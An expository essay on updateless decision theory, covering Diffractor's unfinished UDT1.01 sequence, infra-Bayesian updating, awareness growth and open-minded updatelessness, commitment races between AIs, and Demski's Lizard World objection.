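The shopkeeper's case shows roughly how such a correction works. In the morning, a commitment to refuse is worth $0, but the shopkeeper expects to value refusing at −$50 by the afternoon. The $50 difference is the correction in favour of refusing. Paying needs no correction because it is worth −$20 by both valuations.

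| Action in the afternoon | Later self's estimate | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −$50 | $50 | $0 |
| Pay | −$20 | $0 | −$20 |

With the correction, the shopkeeper refuses. This is worthwhile only if the thief can see in the morning that the shopkeeper decides this way, in which case it prevents the threat, as the safe does. A thief who can't see this makes the threat anyway, and the shopkeeper loses the window.

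Under the complete rule, the agent adds up the four terms for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Three of the terms rest on the beliefs of earlier selves, so one might expect those selves to dominate the choice.

### Promises that bind softly

In Diffractor's scheme, an earlier self contributes a number to the total, and that number can outweigh the later self's own estimates or be outweighed by them. In Diffractor's example, a promise made on the assumption that a life was at stake need not hold when the world turns out to be at stake.

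Suppose an earlier self judged that being the kind of agent that keeps a certain promise was worth one life. The later self discovers that it can save eight billion people, but the obvious way to do so would break the promise. It also thinks of a more elaborate way to save them that keeps the promise, but the extra trouble would be as bad as losing half a life.

| Option | Later self's estimate, in lives | Value of the promise | Total |
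|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise and do nothing else | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Break it and save the world | 8 billion | 0 | 8 billion |
| Save the world by the elaborate plan | 8 billion − 0.5 | 1 | 8 billion + 0.5 |

The later self chooses the elaborate plan. If that plan meant losing two lives instead of half a life, breaking the promise would be better. The promise still counts in an emergency, but only as much as the earlier self valued it.

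This lets the agent respond to emergencies that its earlier self did not foresee. But it also makes the agent rely on its later self's estimate of how serious the emergency is, and a later self that tends to exaggerate will break promises it should have kept.

To work out how often earlier selves determine what the agent does, Diffractor uses a quantity called *influence*, which measures how much the agent's action in one situation changes the probability of an event elsewhere. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the agent's action in some situation can change the probability of an important early event by 3 percentage points. From the early self's point of view, the action's effect through that event is worth at most 0.03, and its ordinary effects are worth at most the probability that the situation arises. If that probability is 20 per cent, the ordinary effects will usually determine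 the action, but if it is 0.1 per cent, the effect through the early event usually will.

Local affineness limits the total of all the influences on one event to 100 percentage points. If the agent's influence on the early event exceeds the situation's probability in each of a set of situations, the probabilities of those situations add up to less than the influences, and so to no more than 1. The sum of these probabilities is the average number of times the agent will find itself in one of the situations. So the agent can expect to put the early event ahead of its present circumstances about once at most.

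This limit does not hold in the environment that rewards only one exact policy, because every decision there has a large influence on the start. Where the limit does hold, it holds only on average, so the agent might keep deferring to its early self in a course of events that the early self thought very improbable.

### Updating without forgetting the other branches

Diffractor explains much of the scheme by comparing it with an update rule from *infra-Bayesianism*, a mathematical framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. The rule was Diffractor's only example of how an agent can update on what it sees and remain dynamically consistent.

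In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy explains that the framework is for agents whose world is too complicated for any hypothesis they could hold. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that agree on some things and can differ on others. For example, the set might contain every distribution in which the even-numbered digits of a sequence are all 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered digits. The agent values a policy by its worst expected utility across the set. It can also hold many hypotheses and assign probabilities to them, so it does not expect the worst about everything.

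To deal with Omega, the agent leaves Omega's prediction open. It then assumes that if a test ever shows the prediction to be false, infinite utility follows. This sounds odd, but no observation will contradict it if Omega is never wrong. A false prediction that comes to light can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as though Omega will be right. For counterfactual mugging, the expected utilities before the toss are:

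| Policy | Omega predicts "pay" | Omega predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $45 | Infinite | $45 |
| Refuse on tails | Infinite | $0 | $0 |

The agent plans to pay. But if it sees tails and updates each distribution in the ordinary way, it no longer counts what happens if the coin lands heads. Paying is now worth −$10 at worst and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses.

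The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping three things for each distribution in the set:

- the probability, as judged beforehand, of getting into the present situation
- what will happen from here on
- the expected utility from all the ways of not getting here, each weighted by its probability

The agent multiplies the expected utility from here on by the probability of getting here, then adds the utility from elsewhere. After tails, the probability of getting here is ½. If Omega predicted "pay", the heads branch contributes ½ × $100 = $50, and if Omega predicted "refuse", it contributes nothing. The agent's two actions now score as follows:

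- Pay: the worst case is that Omega predicted "pay", which gives ½ × (−$10) + $50 = $45.
- Refuse: the worst case is that Omega predicted "refuse", which gives ½ × $0 + $0 = $0.

These are the figures from before the toss, so the agent still pays. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published the rule in 1993, in a different mathematical form.

Of the three quantities, what happens from here on reflects an action's causal effects, the probability of getting here reflects its retrocausal effects, and the utility from elsewhere reflects its acausal effects. The infra-Bayesian agent takes all three from one set of initial beliefs, but Diffractor's agent also changes its mind by thinking. Its selves can therefore disagree about how much an action affects other branches, so it needs a rule for choosing which self's estimate to use.

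Filan says that infinite utility seems like a hack. In a later version, Kosoy and Appel instead have a false prediction lead to a hypothesis that contains no distributions, which represents an impossibility. The worst-case utility over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the results are the same.

The method has a limit, which appears in a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent and Omega fills the closed box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees it full and nothing shows that Omega was wrong. The agent therefore has to count this error among its possible worst cases. Such problems violate a condition Kosoy calls *pseudocausality*, which requires that a choice the agent has no chance of facing not affect what happens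 to the agent.

The hitchhiker faces the same difficulty. If Omega wrongly predicts that the hitchhiker won't pay and leaves it in the desert, the hitchhiker never reaches a cash machine to prove Omega wrong, so the worst case is death whether or not its policy is to pay. If Omega gave rides regardless of its prediction, even very rarely, an agent that pays would have some chance of proving Omega wrong. Since any chance of infinite utility is infinitely good, the agent would again plan as though Omega were right.

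The update also requires the agent to know what it would have done in the branches that didn't happen. As a shortcut, Diffractor proposes estimating only how much an action in one situation helps or harms the agent overall. Similarly, a person might think that refusing to reveal secrets does them good in general, without being able to list the occasions when it does. For an agent with two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, the shortcut reduces the number of values it has to track from about 4 million to a few thousand.

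### How good the rule is

The algorithm in *UDT1.01* searches for improvements to the policy the agent expects to follow. The agent estimates how expected utility would change if it took each action slightly more often, then takes the action that looks best.

Deferring in this way can lead an agent to randomize sensibly. In the Surprise Game, the best policy is to fight the monster a quarter of the time. The agent fights if it thinks it is less than 25 per cent likely to fight, because fighting slightly more often then looks better, and plays safe if it thinks it is more than 25 per cent likely to fight. If it predicts its own behaviour well, its estimate will settle close to 25 per cent, and it won't be able to tell whether the estimate will end up above or below that. It then fights about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin.

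Diffractor claims that UDT1.01 is optimal in the following sense. Consider any way the agent might respond, in any situation it could have planned for, to what it has worked out since. By the agent's own judgment, replacing a little of that response with UDT1.01 helps at least as much as replacing the same amount with any other method. Diffractor compares this to finding that the best small change to any meal is to replace a bit of it with salt, which would make the ideal meal a block of salt.

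But a series of small improvements can lead to the wrong policy. An agent that faces the red and green buttons and expects to press red 80 per cent of the time will find it better to press red even more often, so it gets stuck on red. Diffractor accepts this risk and sets aside the problem of coordinating across branches, hoping that a search among a huge number of policies will rarely get badly stuck, much as neural network training usually works without a guarantee.

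The claim also depends on assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong. One is about how the agent's early estimates relate to its later ones, and Diffractor had difficulty with it when trying to build the rule around a logical inductor.

### Asking an early self a new question

A later self will often need an earlier self's opinion on something that the earlier self never considered. According to *UDT1.01*, the earlier self's beliefs therefore have to be something like a program that can work out an answer on request, rather than a finished list.

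The early self's thinking time has to be limited, because with unlimited time it would no longer be an early self. Diffractor suggests giving it time in proportion to the length of the question. Omega can ask about the trillionth digit of pi in a few seconds, which isn't long enough for the agent to calculate the digit, so the agent pays. If Omega asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent sees the answer at once and keeps its money. If Omega spends several months specifying a digit's position by reciting "one plus one plus one", the agent can calculate the digit in that time and refuse to pay.

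An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions this way. Its traders may consult the price of any statement before betting on any other, so nobody can compute one price without computing all of them. The market also has to check that no trader has overspent, but a trader that can answer any question may have bet on infinitely many statements.

Diffractor solves this by arranging the statements like rooms in a hotel with infinitely many floors, with short statements on the lower floors and longer ones higher up. A trader carries its money upwards. On each floor it may use only prices from that floor or below, from the same day or earlier, to decide how much money to leave there and how much to take up. Each price now depends on only finitely many others, and the market can always calculate how much a trader has left to spend. An early market can therefore price any statement someone later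 asks about.

This arrangement creates three new difficulties. The first is that a trader can no longer use the prices of longer statements when it bets on a shorter one. Suppose a share that pays out the agent's utility costs 40 cents today, while the prices of longer statements imply that it will cost 60 cents on average tomorrow. A trader would normally buy until the two prices agreed. Now it can't, because the evidence comes from longer statements, so the agent's current estimate can keep differing from the estimate it expects to have later. Diffractor's argument that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow UDT1.01 depends on this kind of bet.

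Influence is another problem, because a trader can push a price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent if nobody bets against it. Market prices can therefore make the agent's action appear to matter greatly in a vast number of situations, at almost no cost to anyone. The limit on total influence then fails, and the agent may stay bound by bad early plans. Diffractor thinks an auction could restore the limit, because traders would have to bet a lot of money to claim that a situation is important, but has not worked out how to run one.

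Finally, the early market's beliefs about sufficiently distant questions will be worthless. Unless a trader keeps reserving some of its limited money for ever more distant questions, there is a point beyond which it has almost nothing left. A more patient trader can then set the prices beyond that point to anything it likes. Diffractor concludes that influence has to shrink with distance, so that a self in the far future can ignore its earliest selves and consult a later one.

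### An unfinished sequence

Diffractor announced a sequence of ten posts, *UDT1.01*, and promised an algorithm in the eighth. The sequence's page is dated 31 March 2024, and in December 2025 it still listed only the first five posts. These don't include the algorithm or a full discussion of the assumptions behind the optimality claim. Diffractor said at the outset that the attempt to turn updateless decision theory into a working algorithm "didn't quite succeed", and in the fifth post urged someone else to work on the problem of early beliefs.

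Nobody appears to have published a continuation. Demski and colleagues returned in 2025 to the question of when an agent can trust its later choices, but their theorems are about UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Their assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax serves much the same purpose as Diffractor's assumption about waiting, since both require the earlier self to expect to do at least as well by leaving a choice open as by settling it now.

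## Plans made before a relevant possibility was thought of

In every case so far, the earlier self could assign probabilities to what it did not know. Monday's self did not know how well Omega predicts, but it could give each level of accuracy a probability. But someone who discovers an important rule halfway through a board game had not given that rule any probability, even a low one, because they had never thought of it.

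An agent is *unaware* of a possibility it hasn't thought of, and *uncertain* about one it has thought of but doesn't know to be true or false. *Awareness growth* occurs when an agent thinks of a possibility for the first time.

Updating cannot substitute for awareness growth. Suppose a detective is certain that either the butler or the cook poisoned the host. However the detective updates, the two suspects' probabilities still add up to 100 per cent. The detective can't assign the gardener any probability until he or she thinks of the gardener, and even then the old probabilities don't determine what the new ones should be.

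The detective can start again, but an updateless agent intends to keep to its plan. Even if the plan covers what the agent now sees, the agent chose it by comparing policies across only the possibilities it knew about then.

### The race to commit

An agent could protect itself by thinking for a long time before fixing any plan. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that other agents may make waiting too harmful. The argument is about *consequentialists*, by which Kokotajlo means agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent threatens anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.

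When two such agents meet, the one that commits first has a great advantage. The two drivers heading for a collision, for example, are playing *Chicken*, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent is late if it already knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own choice, regardless of clock time. It can learn of that commitment by reasoning as well as by watching, so a driver who works out that the other will never swerve has already lost.

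Each agent gains by committing before the others, so they commit while they still understand little, though all of them would do better if everyone learned more first. One objection is that no clever agent would make a disastrous commitment. Kokotajlo replies that agents gain by committing before they become clever. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do that early too. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

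Early commitments can clash even when both sides mean them defensively. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

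Suppose the two AIs have $12 to divide, and the one that uses the Nash solution has no use for more than $6. Its rule gives each AI $6. The other AI's rule gives it $4 and its opponent $8, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could have gained. One AI insists on $6 and the other on $8, so each sees the other as a bully and they go to war. They might have avoided this if either had thought of the other's rule before committing.

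### Alice and the crazy predictor

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what an agent should do when it discovers such a gap in a plan it has already committed to. In their version of Chicken, Alice plays against a predictor that moves first. It either dares, by driving straight on, or swerves, and Alice sees its move before making her own. But the predictor foresees her whole policy perfectly and makes the move that is best for itself against that policy.

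Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. She will dare if she sees the predictor swerve, so she only has to decide what to do if it dares.

- If her policy is to dare anyway, the predictor foresees a crash and swerves, so she gets 0.
- If her policy is to swerve, the predictor dares, so she gets −1.

She should therefore plan to dare, although swerving would be better for her if she ever saw the predictor dare.

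Now suppose she knows that the predictor might be of another type, which Macé and colleagues call crazy. A crazy predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. It need not be irrational, since it might have unusual preferences or might have committed itself on some principle of fairness. If Alice gives this type probability *p*, her two policies are worth:

- Dare whatever the predictor does: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*
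- Swerve if the predictor dares: (1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × (−1) = −1

Swerving is better when −1 is greater than −10*p*, or when *p* is above 1/10. An updateful Alice would swerve whatever *p* was, because once the predictor has dared she can only choose between −1 and −10. A normal predictor would foresee this and always dare against her.

So far Alice has only been uncertain, and she can use ordinary updatelessness to decide what to do. But suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors when she makes her plan. She plans to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. When the predictor dares instead, she considers for the first time that it might be crazy.

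### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A *closed-mindedly* updateless agent ignores its new awareness and sticks to its plan, so Alice dares and crashes. Such an agent is dynamically consistent, but it keeps acting on a view of the world it knows is incomplete. Its plan may also stop making sense, for example if the newly discovered rule of the board game forbids the planned move. Macé and colleagues suggest that in such cases the agent could follow the nearest plan still available or be open-minded instead.

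An *open-mindedly* updateless agent asks what its prior should have been if it had been aware at the outset of everything it is aware of now. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then switches to the one that is best by this revised prior. This differs from updating because Alice adds crazy predictors to her list of possibilities but does not treat the predictor's daring as evidence that it is crazy.

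Suppose she thinks she should have given the two types equal probability. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she instead thinks she should have given the crazy type only 5 per cent, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes, even though she can see the predictor coming. She accepts the crash for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega after tails.

Open-mindedness can also leave Alice worse off. Suppose her revised prior puts *p* above 1/10, so she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors. A normal predictor foresees that if it dares, she will think of them and swerve. It therefore dares, whereas it would have swerved if Alice had been closed-minded.

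| Alice's response to a daring predictor | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare (closed-minded) | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve (open-minded) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if some opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent's new policy then does worse against that opponent than its old policy would have. Here the normal predictor exploits Alice, who gets −1 from it instead of 0.

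They therefore define two open-minded agents. The *optimal* one always follows the best policy according to its revised prior. The *unexploitable* one does the same unless this would let someone exploit it, in which case it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew. An unexploitable Alice dares, as a closed-minded one does.

Alice cannot always be both optimal and unexploitable. By swerving instead of daring, she loses 1 against a normal predictor and gains 9 against a crazy one. If the predictor is crazy with probability *p*, swerving gains her 9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1 on average. When *p* is above 1/10, swerving is therefore optimal but exploitable, and daring is her only unexploitable policy. When *p* is below 1/10, daring is both optimal and unexploitable, so the two agents behave alike.

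Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal agent. If Alice stands by her revised prior and rejects any policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that opponents will sometimes exploit her. They think the unexploitable agent gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

They also ask when an optimal open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. It might do so to save computation, because it expected to acquire beliefs or goals that it doesn't endorse now, or because other agents would then treat it differently. For example, a fixed plan may be easier for them to simulate and so work better as a commitment. The argument from dynamic consistency could therefore still apply to an open-minded agent, especially one in a commitment race.

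### Opponents who choose what Alice becomes aware of

In the comments on the post, Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness doesn't end the race. If agents revise their priors whenever they become aware of something, each can influence the others by committing to a strategy the others haven't thought of. Once the others notice it, they revise their priors to include it and conclude that they should have planned to give in. Agents would then race to surprise each other with such commitments.

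One of the post's writers replied that this leaves Alice no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start. If she had known about crazy predictors and thought them likely enough, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Opponents can influence her only by telling her things she would have wanted to know beforehand. Kokotajlo answered that the same argument would excuse ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats would also have planned to give in if they had foreseen them. Kokotajlo still found it plausible that open-minded agents would suffer less from the race than consequentialists.

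The reply works in this game because there is only one thing for Alice to discover. If there were several, an opponent who could choose among them might show her just one. Suppose there are eleven types of predictor, one crazy and ten that behave like the normal one, and Alice spreads her prior evenly over the types she knows. If she knows all eleven, she gives the crazy type probability 1/11. Daring is then worth about −0.91, so she dares. If she has thought of only one normal type and the crazy one, she gives the crazy type probability 1/2 and swerves. A normal predictor therefore gains by making her aware of the crazy type and leaving her unaware of the other nine normal types.

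### How to revise a prior

Alice's decision now depends on what probability she should have given to crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues do not say how to find it. They would like agents to have general principles for setting priors, such as treating possibilities evenly or favouring simple ones, and to apply these again whenever they become aware of new possibilities. Alice might also ask how often evolution would produce opponents who prefer a crash to giving way.

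The best-known rule for revising old probabilities is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed. It preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities the agent already knew. Suppose the detective gave the butler 60 per cent and the cook 40, and now gives the gardener 50. The butler then gets 30 per cent and the cook 20. But the rule doesn't determine the gardener's probability, so it cannot help Alice, who knew of only one type of predictor and needs a probability for the new one.

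The rule can also give wrong answers about the old possibilities. The philosopher Anna Mahtani shows this in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2021) with the example of a guest who hears someone singing in the shower of a friend's flat. The guest thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or the friend, Bob. Bob is a tenant, so the guest also gives a probability of one half to the singer being a tenant. Then the guest realizes that the flat may have a second tenant. The rule requires "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" to stay equally likely, which leaves no probability for the singer being the second tenant.

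Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction on the rule would fix this, and that we need to consider the attitudes people are disposed to take towards propositions they haven't yet thought of. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also reject the rule as a general requirement, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, if the detective realizes that the poison may have been in the soup instead of the wine, the cook becomes a stronger suspect relative to the butler.

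Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, gives another counterexample. Someone who knows nothing about their friend Jan's politics assigns a probability of one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. After learning that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, they assign one quarter to each of the four positions. They now consider Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, though they previously considered the two equally likely. Pettigrew finds this reasonable, because they would have set their prior this way if they had known of all four positions from the start. An open-minded agent revises its prior in the same way.

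Pettigrew then takes six arguments for updating in the ordinary way on new evidence and applies them to awareness growth. They all agree about evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth:

- **Anything is allowed.** Some of the arguments ask which way of changing one's beliefs has the highest expected utility by the prior. The prior cannot answer this for awareness growth, because it says nothing about which new possibilities might come to mind. As soon as someone considers a particular one, they are already aware of it.
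- **The prior must be an average of the beliefs one might come to have.** Otherwise, one would accept a set of bets that was sure to lose. But this rules out very little. Someone who thinks Jan equally likely to be on the left or the right could plan to raise the right to 7/12 on learning of one distinction, provided they would lower it to 5/12 on learning of another.
- **Old probabilities must stay the same.** This follows from arguments that use the prior to judge the new beliefs directly, but only when a known possibility divides into finer ones. It seems too strict, because it forbids giving one quarter to each of the four positions. When the possibility is wholly new, the same arguments impose no constraint.

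Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains how we respond to new possibilities much less than how we respond to new evidence. A prior binds someone only while they still hold the outlook it represents, and thinking of a new possibility can make them abandon that outlook. Usually this affects only some of their beliefs. Thinking of a fourth political position, for example, may unsettle someone's beliefs about Jan's politics without changing their estimate of the number of white rhinos. But there is no rule for when a prior should stop binding someone.

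This freedom matters more to an updateless agent than to other agents, because evidence never corrects its prior. Two equally reasonable Alices might decide that they should have assigned crazy predictors prior probabilities of 5 and 20 per cent respectively, and as a result one would crash and the other would swerve after seeing the same predictor dare.

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by having agents reserve some probability in advance for a *catch-all* proposition, which covers whatever they have not thought of. Orthodox Bayesianism is the view that rational agents hold probabilities and update them on evidence. Its critics regard catch-all propositions as defective and conclude that the view cannot accommodate awareness growth. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that this criticism fails and that orthodox Bayesianism suits awareness growth particularly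 well. On this account, becoming aware of something means becoming able to make finer distinctions, as when the detective picks out the gardener from "someone else".

A catch-all might have made Alice more cautious about committing. But once she had thought of crazy predictors, she would still have to decide how much of the reserved probability to give them, and whether to judge her plan by the more detailed prior or the old one.

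### When both players are updateless

Alice's predictor only responded to her. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that if both players are updateless, each plans from its own prior, and the two priors may be incompatible. An agent that responds to what the other player does gives that player a way to manipulate it. Agents with different priors will disagree about when responding is worth that risk, so their commitments can clash.

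Suppose both players have Alice's payoffs, and each can commit to daring before learning anything about the other. A player that doesn't commit expects to give way and get −1. If *c* is the probability that the other player has also committed, committing is worth −10*c*, which is better than −1 when *c* is below 1/10. Two players who each estimate *c* at 5 per cent will therefore both commit and crash. Each made the best choice given its prior, but committing so early meant it couldn't correct its mistake by watching the other player.

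How often this would happen depends on how common such priors are, which Soto doesn't claim to know. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on a favourable bet and tend not to last as long as cautious ones. But updateful agents may lose most of their resources to bullies, so it is unclear which kind would survive longer. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same level of updatelessness and reliably avoid races.

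A commenter replied that updatelessness should solve the problem, since an updateless agent can always choose the policy of updating. But it will choose that policy only if its prior favours it, and Soto's concern is that the prior may be wrong. The commenter also suggested that agents could agree on a rule for settling conflicts of interest and then look for the best joint policy. That would require them to think about each other, which the race discourages. They could still do it if each started out confident enough that the others would do their part.

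Yudkowsky argues that a sensible agent need not give in to a committed opponent. Suppose two players are dividing $10. One demands a share, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky regards $5 as fair and would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half, however early it commits.

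Kokotajlo agreed that rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but worried that the AIs people actually build might not, at least while they are immature. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky granted a basic difficulty that he didn't know how to resolve.

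Another commenter pointed out that a rule like Yudkowsky's deters only opponents who respond to it. An opponent might have committed to demanding $6 before learning of the rule, or might sincerely regard $6 as fair. Both players then get nothing about one time in six, which is still much better than certain conflict. The risk is small when the two ideas of fairness are close, but if the opponent demanded $9, both players would get nothing about four times in nine.

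### Recent proposals

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes a similar proposal for artificial superintelligences (ASI). The post argues that such agents need not hurry, because they only have to commit before they look at each other's commitments. Each can claim about half the pie and promise to destroy part of the other's share if the claims overlap. Each also retaliates a little for its own losses, because otherwise an agent could claim 70 per cent without risk. In the post's example, two agents that each claim 51 per cent end up with 47 per cent each.

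Within days, the post's writer found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to give in to any opponent who committed without knowing about the exception. By the post's reasoning, this doesn't hurt the agent, because the exception cannot encourage opponents who don't know about it. But if agents add such exceptions, opponents who commit blindly to extreme demands will win, and the race may begin again. The writer still thought the rule for sharing the pie could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

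The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, returned to commitment races in an April 2026 research agenda. The agenda describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out. They could instead make demands that lapse if the other side has made an incompatible one. But each may fear that its opponent would exploit this by demanding more, just as the normal predictor exploits Alice's willingness to reconsider. The agenda also counts a decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment.

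The agenda recommends *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two AIs could bargain as before but agree to simulate a war if they fail to reach a deal, and to abide by the result. They would not have to agree on what is fair.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on promises that others can check by watching the game. Players might promise not to use certain actions. They might also promise which real moves they will make after each combination of announced moves, and then play a *token game* in which they only announce moves.

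Making conflict less harmful can encourage agents to risk it. If Alice lost 2 in a crash instead of 10, daring would be worth −2*p*, and she would swerve only when *p* was above 1/2. At 20 per cent, for example, she would now dare instead of swerving. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents will therefore join a scheme to reduce the harm from conflict only if joining doesn't lead the others to demand more. The agenda cites a 2024 proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues that agents can each prefer to join, under certain assumptions about how they expect non-joiners to behave. But an AI that commits itself before it has thought of such schemes may make them impossible to use later.

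## Plans made from a prior the agent would no longer choose

Alice's plan failed because she had never thought of crazy predictors. A plan can also fail when the earlier self thought of every relevant possibility but gave some of them poor probabilities. An updateful agent can usually recover, because evidence corrects its probabilities, but an updateless agent keeps judging its policies by the same prior.

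### Paying every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega tosses one fair coin, which lands on tails, and asks the agent for $100. A week later it asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will do so every week forever. If the coin had landed on heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted the agent would have paid after tails. The agent can afford the payments, and it values distant money slightly less than money now, which keeps the totals finite.

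By the prior, a policy gains the following for each week in which it has the agent pay:

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Discounting shrinks this figure for distant weeks but never makes it negative, so the best policy is to pay every week. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000. Over 50 years it will pay about $260,000, for the sake of $26 million in a branch that did not happen.

If Omega tossed a new coin each week, an agent that paid could expect to be about $495,000 ahead after 100 weeks. If Omega tosses only one coin, an agent that has seen tails will never receive anything.

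Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. But one commenter was content to pay for 50 years, and another thought the story was much like a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and that Lizard World makes the case better.

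### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior gives even odds that it lives on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega offers it the usual game for $10 and $100.

Paying is worth $45 if the agent is on Earth, so under the prior's even odds its expected value is ½ × $45 = $22.50. If the lizards' reward is $1,000, the expected value of refusing is ½ × $1,000 = $500. The updateless agent therefore refuses, although it can see that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard. With a reward of $1 million, it would refuse under any prior that gives Lizard World a probability above about 1 in 22,000.

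The lizards could just as well reward people who never take an umbrella. The woman leaving for work has an expected utility of 7.4 if she takes her umbrella only when the sky is dark, and 6 if she never takes it. If the lizards' reward has a utility of 1,000, a prior probability of about 0.14 per cent that such lizards exist is enough to make an updateless woman leave her umbrella at home whenever the sky is dark.

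Lizard World resembles the environment that rewards one exact policy, but the lizards only need to care about a single decision, so Diffractor's local affineness condition doesn't rule them out.

According to Demski, when we say that an updateless agent "solves" counterfactual mugging, we assume three things:

- The agent has already learned a fair amount about the world.
- It has enough evidence to be confident that it faces the problem described.
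- Nothing else in its prior would change its decision.

The last assumption is doubtful for an agent with a broad prior, such as one that gives some probability to every world a computer could simulate. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in.

A commenter asked why this was a special problem for updateless agents, since an updateful agent might also avoid apples all its life if it expected God to reward this after death. Demski replied that an updateful agent has better defences, because evidence can lower the probability of such a God and people can correct the agent's estimates of how good its actions are. Neither reduces the prior probability of Lizard World, which is all that matters to an updateless agent. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may not help either, because the hypothesis needn't single out Earth if the lizards reward the same behaviour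 in many worlds.

Another commenter suggested that lizards who reward an action might cancel out against others who punish it. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but did not expect everything to cancel. The match would have to be very close. Suppose lizards with a probability of 1 per cent give $1 million for refusing Omega, and rivals with a probability of 0.99 per cent give $1 million for paying. Refusing then has a net expected gain of $100 from the lizards, which outweighs the expected gain of about $44 from paying in Omega's game on Earth.

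### Two definitions of learning

Demski proposes two ways to require that an updateless agent learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ the probabilities it would have if it updated P₀ on everything it had observed by time *n*.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time *t*, the agent follows UDT and uses as its prior the probabilities updated up to time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without limit.

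If *f*(*t*) equals *t*, an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning is updateful. Demski intends a function that grows more slowly, so that the agent remains updateless about recent events but eventually accepts older ones as facts. Policy selection has a similar delay, but the delay applies to the agent's thinking.

Suppose *f*(*t*) is *t*/10, rounded down, and the agent learns in week 1 that the coin landed on tails. In weeks 1 to 9 it still uses P₀, so it pays. From week 10 it uses P₁, which gives heads probability zero, so it stops. The table compares it with the other agents over 50 years, without discounting.

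| Agent | Total after tails | Total after heads | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | −$260,000 | $26 million | about $12.9 million |
| Eventual Learning, with the delay above | −$900 | $90,000 | $44,550 |
| Updateful | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the same agent can keep paying. In week 50 it uses its probabilities from week 5, which reflect how Omega had behaved by then but not the latest toss.

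No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT in the repeated mugging. From some time on, it would have to pay every week to maximize expected utility by P₀ and refuse every week to maximize it by P₁. An agent can satisfy Learning-UDT only if the same actions eventually maximize expected utility by both its prior and its updated probabilities, which never happens here.

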